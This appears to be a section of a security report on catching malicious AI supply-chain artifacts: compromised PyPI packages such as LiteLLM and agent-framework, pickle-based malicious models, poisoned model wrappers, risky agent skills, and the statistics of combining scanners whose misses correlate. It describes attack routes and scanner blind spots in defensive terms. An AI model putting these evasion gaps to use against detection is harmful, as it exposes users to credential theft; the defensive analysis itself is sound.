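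A third approach is to install the package in a sandbox and record what it does. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s Package Analysis project monitors package indexes for new uploads and tests them in isolated containers. Brown and Wheeler (2022) explain in *Introducing Package Analysis* that the project records which files a package opens, which addresses it contacts and which commands it runs. In its first month, it identified more than 200 malicious packages on PyPI and npm, the main index for JavaScript. Like a dynamic model scanner, it can miss code that runs only on a particular date or machine.

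All these methods must deal with harmless packages that behave a little like malware. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested Bandit4Mal, which flags sensitive operations. It caught 94.4 per cent of the malicious packages but also flagged 822 harmless ones, so about half its warnings were wrong. *MalGuard* (2025) found that Bandit4Mal often mistakes normal network and file operations for attacks, and that an earlier version of GuardDog was oversensitive to certain functions. Datadog redesigned GuardDog's scoring partly because version 2.0 listed every match without an overall judgement.

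A company that uses a limited set of packages can accept a much higher false-positive rate than PyPI can, because it has fewer packages to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested a machine-learning detector in two settings for 37 days each. On 91,949 packages from PyPI, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms a day. At a software company that monitored 1,596 packages, it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day even with a target of 10 per cent.

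### Compromises of AI packages

In December 2024, an attacker got a cryptocurrency miner into four releases of Ultralytics, the Python package for YOLO models. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) cites an analysis by the security company Snyk, which calls the method a "pwn request", in which an outsider proposes a change to a project that makes the project's automated build system run the outsider's code. The miner was in the package on PyPI but not in the source code on GitHub, so comparing the two could have exposed it. Datadog had already added a rule to GuardDog that makes this comparison.

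The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 used a stolen PyPI token. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the token's exposure to the earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links both compromises to a wider campaign that reached another package, telnyx, three days after LiteLLM. No scanner flagged the LiteLLM compromise. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, researchers at FutureSearch noticed it because a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until their system crashed.

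GuardDog 3.0 gives one of the LiteLLM releases the maximum score of ten. However, Datadog published that result in June, three months after the attack, and the release was in Datadog's collection of known malware. The result shows that the current rules detect this attack, but not that the version available in March would have detected it.

LiteLLM was compromised a second time on 21 October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that a developer had accidentally published a master key in May, and that the team noticed but never revoked it. The attacker used the key to take over the project's GitHub account, then had LiteLLM's own release system build, sign and publish the malicious version. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that this version reached both PyPI and Docker. It would have passed a signature check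 because the official release system had signed it.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports three extra files in each of the release's seven wheels. Two of them ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. The source distribution lacked these files and contained only one suspicious line in its build settings. Anyone who scanned the source distribution but installed a wheel would have missed the extra files.

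Comparing the wheels with the code on GitHub would have revealed the extra files. It would also have found small differences in legitimate LiteLLM releases, because the build process routinely edits a few settings. A useful comparison therefore has to ignore these routine edits and focus on unexpected code.

On 17 November an attacker published two malicious releases of Microsoft's `agent-framework`, a package for building AI agents. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, these releases, too, ran a password stealer each time Python started. Fadilpašić (2026) also reported the attack in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. The package has about 190,000 downloads a month. Automated build systems were especially exposed because many install the newest version a project allows and have access to valuable credentials.

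The three attacks of 2026 left little time for anyone to write an advisory:

| First malicious release | Published (UTC) | Discovered or withdrawn | Scans that could have caught it on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | 24 March, 10:39 | Discovered at 11:48 | Code patterns; sandboxed installation; comparison with GitHub |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October, 11:40 | Frozen on PyPI at 13:23 | Startup-file rules; sandboxed start of Python; comparison with GitHub |
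| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 17 November, 20:35 | Withdrawn by about 21:20 | Startup-file rules; sandboxed start of Python |

A database lookup would have helped only afterwards, to find the machines that had installed the malware. Removing the package from those machines is not enough, because the attacker may already have their passwords. Aikido advises replacing every credential on any machine that installed either release.

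Waiting a day before installing new releases would have avoided all three attacks without any scanner. The delay would also postpone urgent security fixes, so an organisation that adopts it needs a way to make exceptions.

Cruder attacks still occur. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) describes a package from October 2026 with a name chosen to resemble another package's. The package replaced the normal installation command with one that ran harmful code. An install-script rule is designed to catch this, and a name check might have caught it too.

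### When a model and a package are dangerous together

In May 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported three PyPI packages that posed as a development kit for Alibaba's AI services. Each contained a PyTorch model with malware in its pickle. When a program imported one of the packages, the package's startup code loaded the model and the malware ran.

A package scanner that read only the Python code would have found a command to load a model, which is normal for an AI package. A pickle scanner could have examined the model, but only if someone had first extracted it from the package. An organisation can close this gap by having its package scanner pass any model files it finds to its model scanner.

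Model scanners also need the list of installed packages, because those packages can determine whether a model is dangerous. For example, a configuration file written to exploit the Transformers flaw runs the attacker's code on version 5.1.0 but not on a version with the fix. A model scanner that does not check the installed version cannot determine whether the file poses an immediate threat, and a package scanner does not examine the file.

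Pickle files create a similar dependence. When one fails to load because a package is missing, the user will probably install that package. A model that did nothing in the scanner's sandbox may then run malicious code on the user's machine. The model scanner should therefore report every package the file imports from, so that the package scanner can check each one before anyone installs it.

The same list can correct a reachability analysis, which normally starts from the application's own code and may therefore miss a call that a pickle makes to a vulnerable function while loading. Finding such a call makes a flaw that the team had given the lowest priority urgent.

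The harmful part may also be ordinary code around the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) considers an attacker who leaves the weights unchanged, adds a modified wrapper, and uploads both as if they were an official release. The wrapper is the code that connects the model to an application, so comparing the weights with the original would find no difference. According to the paper, signatures and locked dependencies rarely cover templates and configuration files, so these need checking along with the rest of the download.

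An AIBOM can hold the combined results. If it records each model's hash, the packages the model's files import and the versions installed alongside the model, the organisation can use it to find which models use a package named in a new advisory. The organisation can then scan those models again with the package installed.

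## When does adding a scanner reduce the chance of a miss?

Two scanners that each catch 14 of 20 malicious files may together catch anywhere from 14 to all 20, depending on how many files both miss. The correlation between their misses describes this overlap.

Two scanners' misses are independent if a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other. The chance that both miss a malicious file is then the product of their miss rates. If each scanner misses 20 per cent of malicious files, together they would miss 4 per cent. A third independent scanner with the same miss rate would reduce this to 0.8 per cent.

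For two scanners with miss rates m1 and m2 and a correlation of r, the general formula is:

chance that both miss = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

The correlation is zero when the misses are independent and positive when the scanners tend to miss the same files. If both miss rates are 20 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Malicious files that both scanners miss |
|---|---|
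| −0.25 | 0% |
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

At a correlation of −0.25, the lowest possible with these miss rates, each scanner catches everything the other misses, and at 1 the second scanner catches nothing new. At 0.5, the second scanner reduces the share of malicious files missed from 20 to 12 per cent, which is three times the 4 per cent expected if the scanners' misses were independent.

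### Where correlation comes from

Littlewood and Strigini's *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) analysed this problem for intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for attacks. It showed that two systems' misses are correlated whenever the same attacks are hard for both to detect.

Suppose half of all malicious files are ordinary pickles and the other half are pickles in an unusual archive format. One scanner misses 2 per cent of the ordinary files and 38 per cent of the unusual ones, an average of 20 per cent. A second scanner has the same miss rates, and within each half its misses are independent of the first scanner's. Together they miss almost none of the ordinary files but 14.4 per cent of the unusual ones, or 7.2 per cent of all malicious files. Multiplying the two averages would give only 4 per cent. If the second scanner instead misses 38 per cent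 of the ordinary files and 2 per cent of the unusual ones, the pair misses only 0.8 per cent of all malicious files.

Scanners' misses can be correlated even when the scanners have no code in common, and shared parts strengthen the correlation. A dangerous function missing from the denylists of both ModelScan and PickleScan may get past both. Scanners that use the same library to open archives are likely to fail on the same damaged files, and classifiers trained on the same malware may all do badly on anything unlike it.

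Developers also influence one another. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) describes earlier research in which many antivirus engines' results followed those of a leading product, perhaps because the developers copied or shared information. The paper also reviews a study in which researchers rescanned 14,000 malware samples daily for over a year and found five groups of engines that tended to change their verdicts at similar times.

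Scanners are less likely to miss the same threats when they use different methods, as static and dynamic scanners do, or examine different parts of a download, as pickle and template scanners do. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer of defence to be strong against whatever is most likely to get past the others.

To choose a pair this way, an organisation needs each scanner's miss rate for each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini give an upper limit on the pair's miss rate that holds even if the misses are not independent. It is the average of the lower of the two miss rates for each type, weighted by how common each type is. The limit is 2 per cent for the scanners with opposite strengths and 20 per cent for those with the same strengths, and the 20 per cent limit does not guarantee any improvement.

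These averages depend on the mix of attacks, which attackers control. If one type of file gets past both scanners, attackers may use it more often, and the pair's miss rate will rise even though neither scanner has changed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The idea that separately written programs will fail independently is much older than model scanning. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system acts on the answer that most of the programs give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

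Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted. The researchers ran the 27 accepted programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

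Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

A program's own failure rate can be a misleading guide to how well it would back up another program. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times. Program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on all 323 of those tests, although the two would have failed together less than once on average if their failures had been independent. Program 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but only 36 of them coincided with failures of program 8. Program 22 would therefore have been a better backup for program 8 than program 20 would, even though program 20 failed a tenth as often.

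Some of the shared mistakes came from misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer stores numbers with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

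Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result came from one small application and might not extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about the work.

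Scanner developers are less isolated than those students were, because they can read each other's open-source code and the same security advisories. But they don't have to follow a common specification and can choose completely different methods. The experiment is therefore good evidence against assuming that scanners fail independently, but it can't be used to estimate the correlation between any particular pair. Correlated failures may matter more as new scanners become cheaper to build. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs. Several scanners written by the same language model could easily share its mistakes.

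### Ten antivirus engines

In 2008, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian applied the idea to malware in *CloudAV*, calling the approach "N-version protection". VirusTotal already ran many antivirus engines on files that people uploaded by hand. With CloudAV, a small program on each computer automatically sent new files to a central service with ten antivirus engines and two tools that ran the files and monitored their behaviour.

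They tested the antivirus engines on malware collected over a year. For samples less than a week old, the average detection rates were:

| Number of engines | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% |
| 3 | 84.8% |
| 5 | 90.5% |
| 10 | 94.4% |

The second engine added 18 percentage points, while the last five together added about four. Based on each engine's published rate, an average pair would have missed 16 per cent of the samples if misses were independent. The actual pairs missed 22.4 per cent, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.3. About one sample in 18 got past all ten engines, compared with about one in 18,000 if misses were independent.

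The choice of engines mattered as much as their number. The best single engine detected 78.6 per cent of the week-old samples, while the worst group of three detected 69.1 per cent. The best group of three detected 93.6 per cent, almost as many as all ten engines. ClamAV, which detected 46.8 per cent alone, added 24.6 points to Avast but only 2.3 points to Kaspersky. It would have added about ten points to Kaspersky if the two engines' misses had been independent.

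In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) obtained more favourable results by submitting 1,599 malicious files to VirusTotal every day for up to 30 days. They left out the six worst of the 32 engines to avoid exaggerating the benefit of combining them. None of the remaining 26 detected every file on every day, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, as did just over half the groups of three. Adding engines also shortened the time before at least one vendor had a signature for a new file.

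Even here the misses were far from independent. At least one file got past 14 engines on the same day, which would be practically impossible if the engines were independent and each missed fewer than 10 per cent of files. VirusTotal also shares the files it receives with all the vendors, so the researchers' own submissions may have improved the engines' results. An organisation scanning a new, targeted file cannot count on that improvement.

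Both studies support using a second engine, but not multiplying miss rates to predict the benefit. Their figures are for antivirus engines, which mostly recognise malware that someone has already studied, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to model scanners.

### Combining two verdicts

An organisation with two scanners needs a rule for files on which they disagree. Under the any-flag rule, it holds back a file if either scanner flags it, and under the both-flag rule, only if both do.

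Suppose an organisation scans 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious. (Casey and colleagues found a similar proportion.) Scanners A and B each miss 20 per cent of the malicious files. A flags 4 per cent of harmless files and B flags 25 per cent, close to the rates Qin and colleagues measured for ModelScan and PickleScan. The miss rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that all errors are independent and all scans finish. These are the average results over many such batches:

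| Rule | Malicious files caught | Malicious files missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8.0 | 20% | 400 | 2.0% |
| B alone | 8.0 | 20% | 2,498 | 0.3% |
| Any-flag | 9.6 | 4% | 2,797 | 0.3% |
| Both-flag | 6.4 | 36% | 100 | 6.0% |

The any-flag rule passes a harmless file only if both scanners pass it, which happens 0.96 × 0.75 = 72 per cent of the time, so it raises a false alarm on the other 28 per cent. The both-flag rule catches a malicious file only if both scanners detect it, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time.

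Adding B to A under the any-flag rule catches 1.6 more malicious files and raises about 2,400 more false alarms, or 1,500 for each extra malicious file. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the extra alarms would take about 200 hours. If B had A's false-positive rate, the rule would catch the same number of malicious files with 783 false alarms in total. An organisation choosing a second scanner for this rule should therefore look closely at its false-positive rate as well as at what it catches.

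If the correlation between the scanners' misses is 0.5, the any-flag rule misses 12 per cent of malicious files instead of 4. B then detects an average of only 0.8 more malicious files than A alone, while adding the same number of false alarms as before. The both-flag rule misses fewer files, 28 per cent instead of 36, because the scanners more often detect the same ones. False alarms can be correlated too. If B flags every harmless file that A flags, requiring both flags still leaves all 400 of A's false alarms.

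Adding scanners under an any-flag rule can also fail to catch anything new. In eBay's benchmark, Lan and colleagues found that adding ModelScan and Fickling to ModelAudit produced no new detections and removed none of ModelAudit's false alarms. Hugging Face uses a version of this rule by displaying the most severe label from any of its scanners, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that this increases false positives.

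With more scanners, an organisation can set a threshold between the two extremes. Oberheide and colleagues collected 12 harmless files that at least one of their engines had flagged, then counted how many remained flagged as they required more engines to agree:

| Engines that must flag a file | Malware missed | False alarms remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2 |
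| 4 | 6.1% | 0 |

Requiring a second flag removed seven of the 12 false alarms and lowered detection by only 1.4 points. The loss was small because there were ten engines, so most malware had many chances to be flagged twice. In an organisation with two scanners, both would have to flag a file, and detection would fall much more. Twelve files are also too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

A threshold is less useful if some of the scanners are near copies. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) examined scanners for malicious web addresses and found groups of highly correlated scanners, which it warns may degrade rules based on counting flags. A second flag adds little evidence if one scanner copies the other, and more if the two use different methods. All of these rules also need to treat unfinished scans separately. If a rule requires both scanners to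 flag a file and counts an unfinished scan as a pass, any file that crashes one scanner will get through.

### Why most alarms are false

Even the both-flag rule, the strictest in the example, produces about 16 false alarms for every real one. This is because there are 999 harmless files for each malicious one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence, gives the share of alarms that are real:

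share of alarms that are real = p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the proportion of files that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. For scanner A, p is 0.001, d is 0.8 and f is 0.04, so 2 per cent of its alarms are real. If A detected every malicious file, that share would rise only to 2.4 per cent. For half its alarms to be real, A's false-positive rate would have to fall from 4 per cent to about 0.08 per cent.

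Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that search computer logs for intruders. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real.

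Axelsson believed that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms. He did not test this, but in the example, a little inattention would be enough to cancel the benefit of a second scanner. Suppose a reviewer examines A's 400 false alarms carefully and blocks all eight malicious files. With the any-flag rule, the same reviewer has 2,800 alarms to examine. If fatigue leads the reviewer to release more than one in six of the malicious files among them, the organisation blocks fewer than it would with A alone.

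The number of alarms may overstate the review work, because many alarms have the same cause, such as the `getattr` calls in YOLO models. A reviewer who understands that cause can deal with similar files quickly.

### Sending doubtful files to a slower scanner

In a cascade, a cheap scanner checks every file and sends only the doubtful ones to a more expensive one. Suppose scanner C misses 5 per cent of malicious files and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It takes 4.2 seconds per file, as DITTO did in the tests by Qin and colleagues, while A and B take 0.2 seconds each. If all errors are again independent, the 10,000 files give these results:

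| Arrangement | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Scanning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C on the files B flags | 7.6 | 25 | 3.5 hours |
| A and B, then C on the files either flags | 9.1 | 28 | 4.4 hours |
| C on every file | 9.5 | 100 | 11.7 hours |

When C scans only the files that B flags, the cascade misses 24 per cent of the malicious files, more than B misses by itself. C never scans the two malicious files that B passes, and it wrongly clears some of those that B flags. The cascade saves time by skipping unnecessary scans, but it is still a both-flag rule, so it reduces false alarms and cannot reduce misses.

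Using both A and B to select files catches more than either alone and leaves only 28 false alarms for a person to review, compared with 2,797 under the any-flag rule. The first stage, which selects files, should therefore miss as little as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, and the second stage should be precise. Files that the first-stage scanners fail to finish should also go to C.

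The figure of 28 is probably too low, however. The harmless files that A or B flags may also be the ones C is most likely to flag. If all of C's false alarms were on files that A or B had already flagged, the cascade would raise 100 false alarms, as many as running C on every file.

The time saved may not be worth much either. Scanning 10,000 files with C takes less than 12 hours on one machine and catches the most malicious files of the three arrangements. A cascade makes more sense when the slow or expensive step is a paid service, a long sandbox run or a human review. An organisation should also time the scanners on its own machines, because published timings differ widely. ModelScan averaged about 0.16 seconds per file in tests by Qin and colleagues, but its median in tests by Lan and colleagues was 14.3 seconds, which would make it the slow stage.

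## What have tests of several scanners on the same files found?

The calculations in the previous section used invented miss rates. Real rates have to come from tests that run several scanners on the same files. The most useful tests also show which files each scanner caught. Test results depend heavily on where the files came from and who decided which were malicious.

### Files built for testing

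In an August 2026 benchmark at eBay, Lan and colleagues ran ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling on 170 pickle and PyTorch files they had built. Some files were variants of others, so the team grouped them into 145 families and counted each family once. They made 70 families malicious and 65 harmless, and left the other ten, which contained damaged files, unlabeled.

| Result | ModelScan | ModelAudit | Fickling |
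|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious families flagged | 22 | 70 | 60 |
| Malicious families left without a verdict | 48 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless families flagged | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Harmless families passed | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless families left without a verdict | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Median time per file | 14.3 seconds | 0.96 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

ModelScan's verdicts were all correct, but it returned one for only 67 of the 135 labelled families, an even lower share than in the tests by Qin and colleagues. ModelAudit and Fickling both flagged all 48 malicious families for which ModelScan returned no verdict.

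That result looks less impressive beside the figures for harmless files, because in this collection a flag from either tool was almost no evidence that a file was malicious. Fickling flagged all 110 labelled families that it judged, so a program that flagged every file it could read would have done just as well. ModelAudit passed only five of the 135.

The benchmark also could not show whether adding another scanner improves on ModelAudit's detection, because ModelAudit alone caught all 70 malicious families. Under a rule that flags a file if any scanner flags it, the other two scanners could neither increase that total nor remove ModelAudit's 60 false alarms.

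Whether some of these warnings count as false alarms depends on an organisation's policy. The harmless files that ModelAudit and Fickling flagged used custom methods of rebuilding objects, which could run code. Lan and colleagues labelled files by their actual behaviour, so they counted the warnings as mistakes, but an organisation that rejects any file capable of running code would count them as correct.

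The files were also unlike most downloads. ModelAudit flagged 92 per cent of the harmless families in this test, compared with 36 per cent of the harmless PickleBall files. Lan and colleagues warn against using their figures as estimates for ordinary use, because all the files were synthetic and the mix of harmless and malicious ones was chosen for the test.

ModelScan was by far the slowest of the three scanners. Its 60-second time limit cannot explain most of the missing verdicts, since 95 per cent of its runs ended within 16.3 seconds. The times include starting the program, and the team did not record the hardware. A median also doesn't show whether a few files took much longer than the rest. In tests by Ali and Case, PickleScan's median time was 0.07 seconds, but its mean was 3.26 seconds and its maximum was about two minutes.

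Lan and colleagues also gave five malicious pickle files misleading names, such as ones ending in ".txt", and the verdicts of all three scanners stayed the same. The test changed only the file names, not the contents, so it does not show how the scanners handle repackaged archives or disguised code.

In the March 2026 SANS study, Nice examined whether static analysis could serve as a "certification gate", a check that a pickle-based model from a hub must pass before entering an organisation's internal registry. Nice saved clean and poisoned models in three common ways, using several types of pickle instruction to inject code into the poisoned ones. The four tools tested were Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and pickletools, a Python module that lists a pickle's instructions.

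The tools could detect injected code without loading a model, but they failed in different ways. Some flagged harmless models too often, while others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice therefore considers it brittle to pass or fail a model based on one tool. A second scanner could cover formats the first one misses, but if a flag from either is enough to fail a model, it could not remove the first one's false alarms.

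Detection rates also depend on the collection of models tested. In *ShadowPickle* (2026), five scanners caught an average of 51 per cent of the malicious models in a new benchmark, compared with 68 per cent in earlier benchmarks.

### Malicious models found on Hugging Face

Ali and Case tested scanners on malicious models that other people had published. They ran their dynamic scanner, ModelShield, on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and confirmed 41 as malicious. They classed only two of these as real-world malware. One was the reverse-shell model that went undetected for three days, and the other collected information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. The same search found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle.

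They then ran four static scanners on the 41 models:

| Format | Malicious models | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | 19 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 16 |
| PyTorch | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Joblib | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| NumPy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Dill | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scikit-learn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 12 | 23 | 33 | 38 |

Fickling caught every raw pickle and ModelAudit caught every file in the other formats, so together they caught all 41 files. This is the best result for two static scanners in any of these tests, but the sample is too small to show how closely their misses are correlated. Fickling missed eight files and ModelAudit missed three. Even if those misses were independent, there would be about a 50% chance that the two scanners never missed the same file.

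The counts by format imply that ModelScan and PickleScan together caught between 24 and 33 of the models, so even in the best case they did no better than Fickling alone. Both denylists lacked the same kinds of network and utility functions, and the two scanners shared several of the format gaps described earlier. An organisation that chose these two because they are well known would have run a second scanner that covered few of the first one's gaps.

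ModelAudit missed three of the 41 models because its scans of them hung. An organisation could therefore have stopped all 41 with ModelAudit alone if it held back files whose scans did not finish; otherwise, it would have needed Fickling as well.

The test cannot measure ModelShield's detection rate, because the sample contains only models that ModelShield had detected. To look for malicious models it had missed, Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on a subset of 10,000 models and inspected every file that at least one of them flagged. Of the 565 flagged files, eight were malicious, and ModelShield had detected five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing harmful with it.

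This search gives the most realistic estimate of how many false alarms an organisation would get from combining several static scanners under an any-flag rule. The scanners flagged 5.6 per cent of the harmless files, a far smaller share than in the eBay benchmark, but that still meant 557 false alarms for eight malicious models. The true number of malicious models could be higher, since nobody inspected the files that every tool had passed.

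### The same files with different labels

Several teams have tested scanners on the files published with *PickleBall* (2025), but their results differ even for the same tool. Ali and Case found that Fickling flagged only two of the 84 malicious files and all 252 harmless ones. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports that Fickling caught every malicious file in a slightly smaller set and flagged 96 of 254 harmless ones. The teams used different versions of Fickling, and perhaps different modes, so an organisation should test the version and mode it plans to use.

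*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis*, which introduces a dynamic scanner called RE-MOAT, also shows how much the labels matter. It scores RE-MOAT and several other tools twice on the same 334 files. The first scoring uses the labels from earlier research, with one correction, and counts 80 files as malicious. The second counts only files that could harm the user's computer, which moves 21 of the 80 to the harmless group. Of those 21, 18 only print a message or do something similar, one fails with an error, one prepares code but never runs it, and one calls a script that is missing from the collection.

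| Tool | Missed, earlier labels | Missed, harm-based labels | False alarms, earlier labels | False alarms, harm-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 7 of 80 | 5 of 59 | 16 of 254 | 35 of 275 |
| ModelTracer | 38 of 80 | 17 of 59 | 1 of 254 | 1 of 275 |
| Fickling | 0 of 80 | 0 of 59 | 96 of 254 | 117 of 275 |
| RE-MOAT | 21 of 80 | 0 of 59 | 0 of 254 | 0 of 275 |

RE-MOAT's output is the same under both sets of labels, but it misses a quarter of the malicious files under the earlier labels and makes no mistakes under the harm-based ones. The benefit of adding ModelScan also depends on the labels. ModelScan's false alarms rise by 19 when the 21 files move to the harmless group, so it must have flagged 19 of them. Under the earlier labels, adding ModelScan with an any-flag rule catches 19 more malicious files and adds 16 false alarms. Under the harm-based labels, it catches no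 more malicious files and adds 35 false alarms.

The harm-based labels suit a researcher studying attacks, but the earlier labels seem more appropriate for an organisation deciding which models to admit, because even a printed message is a sign that someone has added code.

### Agent skills and scanners that rarely agree

The largest comparisons are of agent skills rather than model files. An agent skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an AI agent how to do a task. ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, runs several scanners on each skill.

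*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these scanners on 67,453 skills. VirusTotal checks the files for known malware. A static analyser looks for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector relies partly on a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and requested powers are risky.

| Flagged by | Skills |
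|---|---|
| No scanner | 31,853 |
| SkillSpector only | 26,527 |
| VirusTotal only | 1,821 |
| Static analyser only | 805 |
| Two scanners | 5,979 |
| All three | 468 |

Of the skills with at least one flag, 81.9 per cent had only one. For any two scanners, at most 10.4 per cent of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry needs several layers of checks because each scanner looks for different risks.

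The overlap of 10.4 per cent is low partly because SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static analyser only 4,434. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static analyser did, the overlap would have been only 13.5 per cent. SkillSpector actually flagged 79 per cent of the skills that the static analyser flagged, compared with 49 per cent of all skills. The two scanners therefore agreed much more often than the 10.4 per cent figure suggests. Of the skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 91 per cent.

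The registry's final verdicts give better evidence that the scanners specialise. Of the 206 skills it judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the 25,504 it judged suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged three-quarters and VirusTotal about an eighth. This fits what each scanner is for: VirusTotal looks for malware, and SkillSpector looks for excessive or poorly explained powers.

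These figures are unreliable as detection rates, however, because a language model produced nearly all the final verdicts after reading the three scanners' results. A scanner could therefore influence the verdict used to judge it. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and call the verdicts a "silver standard", as opposed to labels from human experts. They also have an interest in the subject, because they work for NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation.

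Two scanners can disagree without either being wrong. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to a skill that uses an existing login to copy meeting notes to the user's computer. The registry rated the skill clean because the skill does this openly, but a user may still want to know that it has that access.

### Why disagreement does not prove that scanners complement each other

Suppose one scanner flags 100 skills and another flags 100 different ones. If every flag is correct, using both scanners doubles the number of dangerous skills found. If all the second scanner's flags are false alarms, it only adds work. The scanners disagree on 200 skills either way, so someone has to check which flags are correct.

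*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared VirusTotal, a static analyser and a scanner based on a language model on a small part of the same registry. Their results differed for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills for which all three gave a clear result, and all three flagged only 446.

To check the flags, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, and only 276 qualified. They sampled 180 of these, and two people with software security experience judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results. The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 skills that deserved a flag and 111 that did not. A skill deserved a flag if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a broader category than malware.

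Xiong and Zhang weighted the sample to represent all 276 skills:

| Scanner | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static analyser | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

The reviewers thought that 24.2 per cent of the 154 skills that no scanner flagged, or about 37, deserved a flag. The published rates imply that about 107 of all 276 skills deserved one, so the three scanners together caught about 70 of the 107, or 65 per cent. The language-model scanner alone caught about 65 of the 107.

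| Scanners used | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 19% |
| All three, with an any-flag rule | 65% | 31% |

The three scanners often disagreed, but the static analyser and VirusTotal found little that the language-model scanner, the best of the three, had missed. Together they flagged about 25 skills that it had passed, and only four or five of those flags were correct. Picking at random from the skills that no scanner had flagged would have been correct slightly more often. If the three scanners' misses had been independent, together they would have caught about 77 per cent of the skills that should have been flagged.

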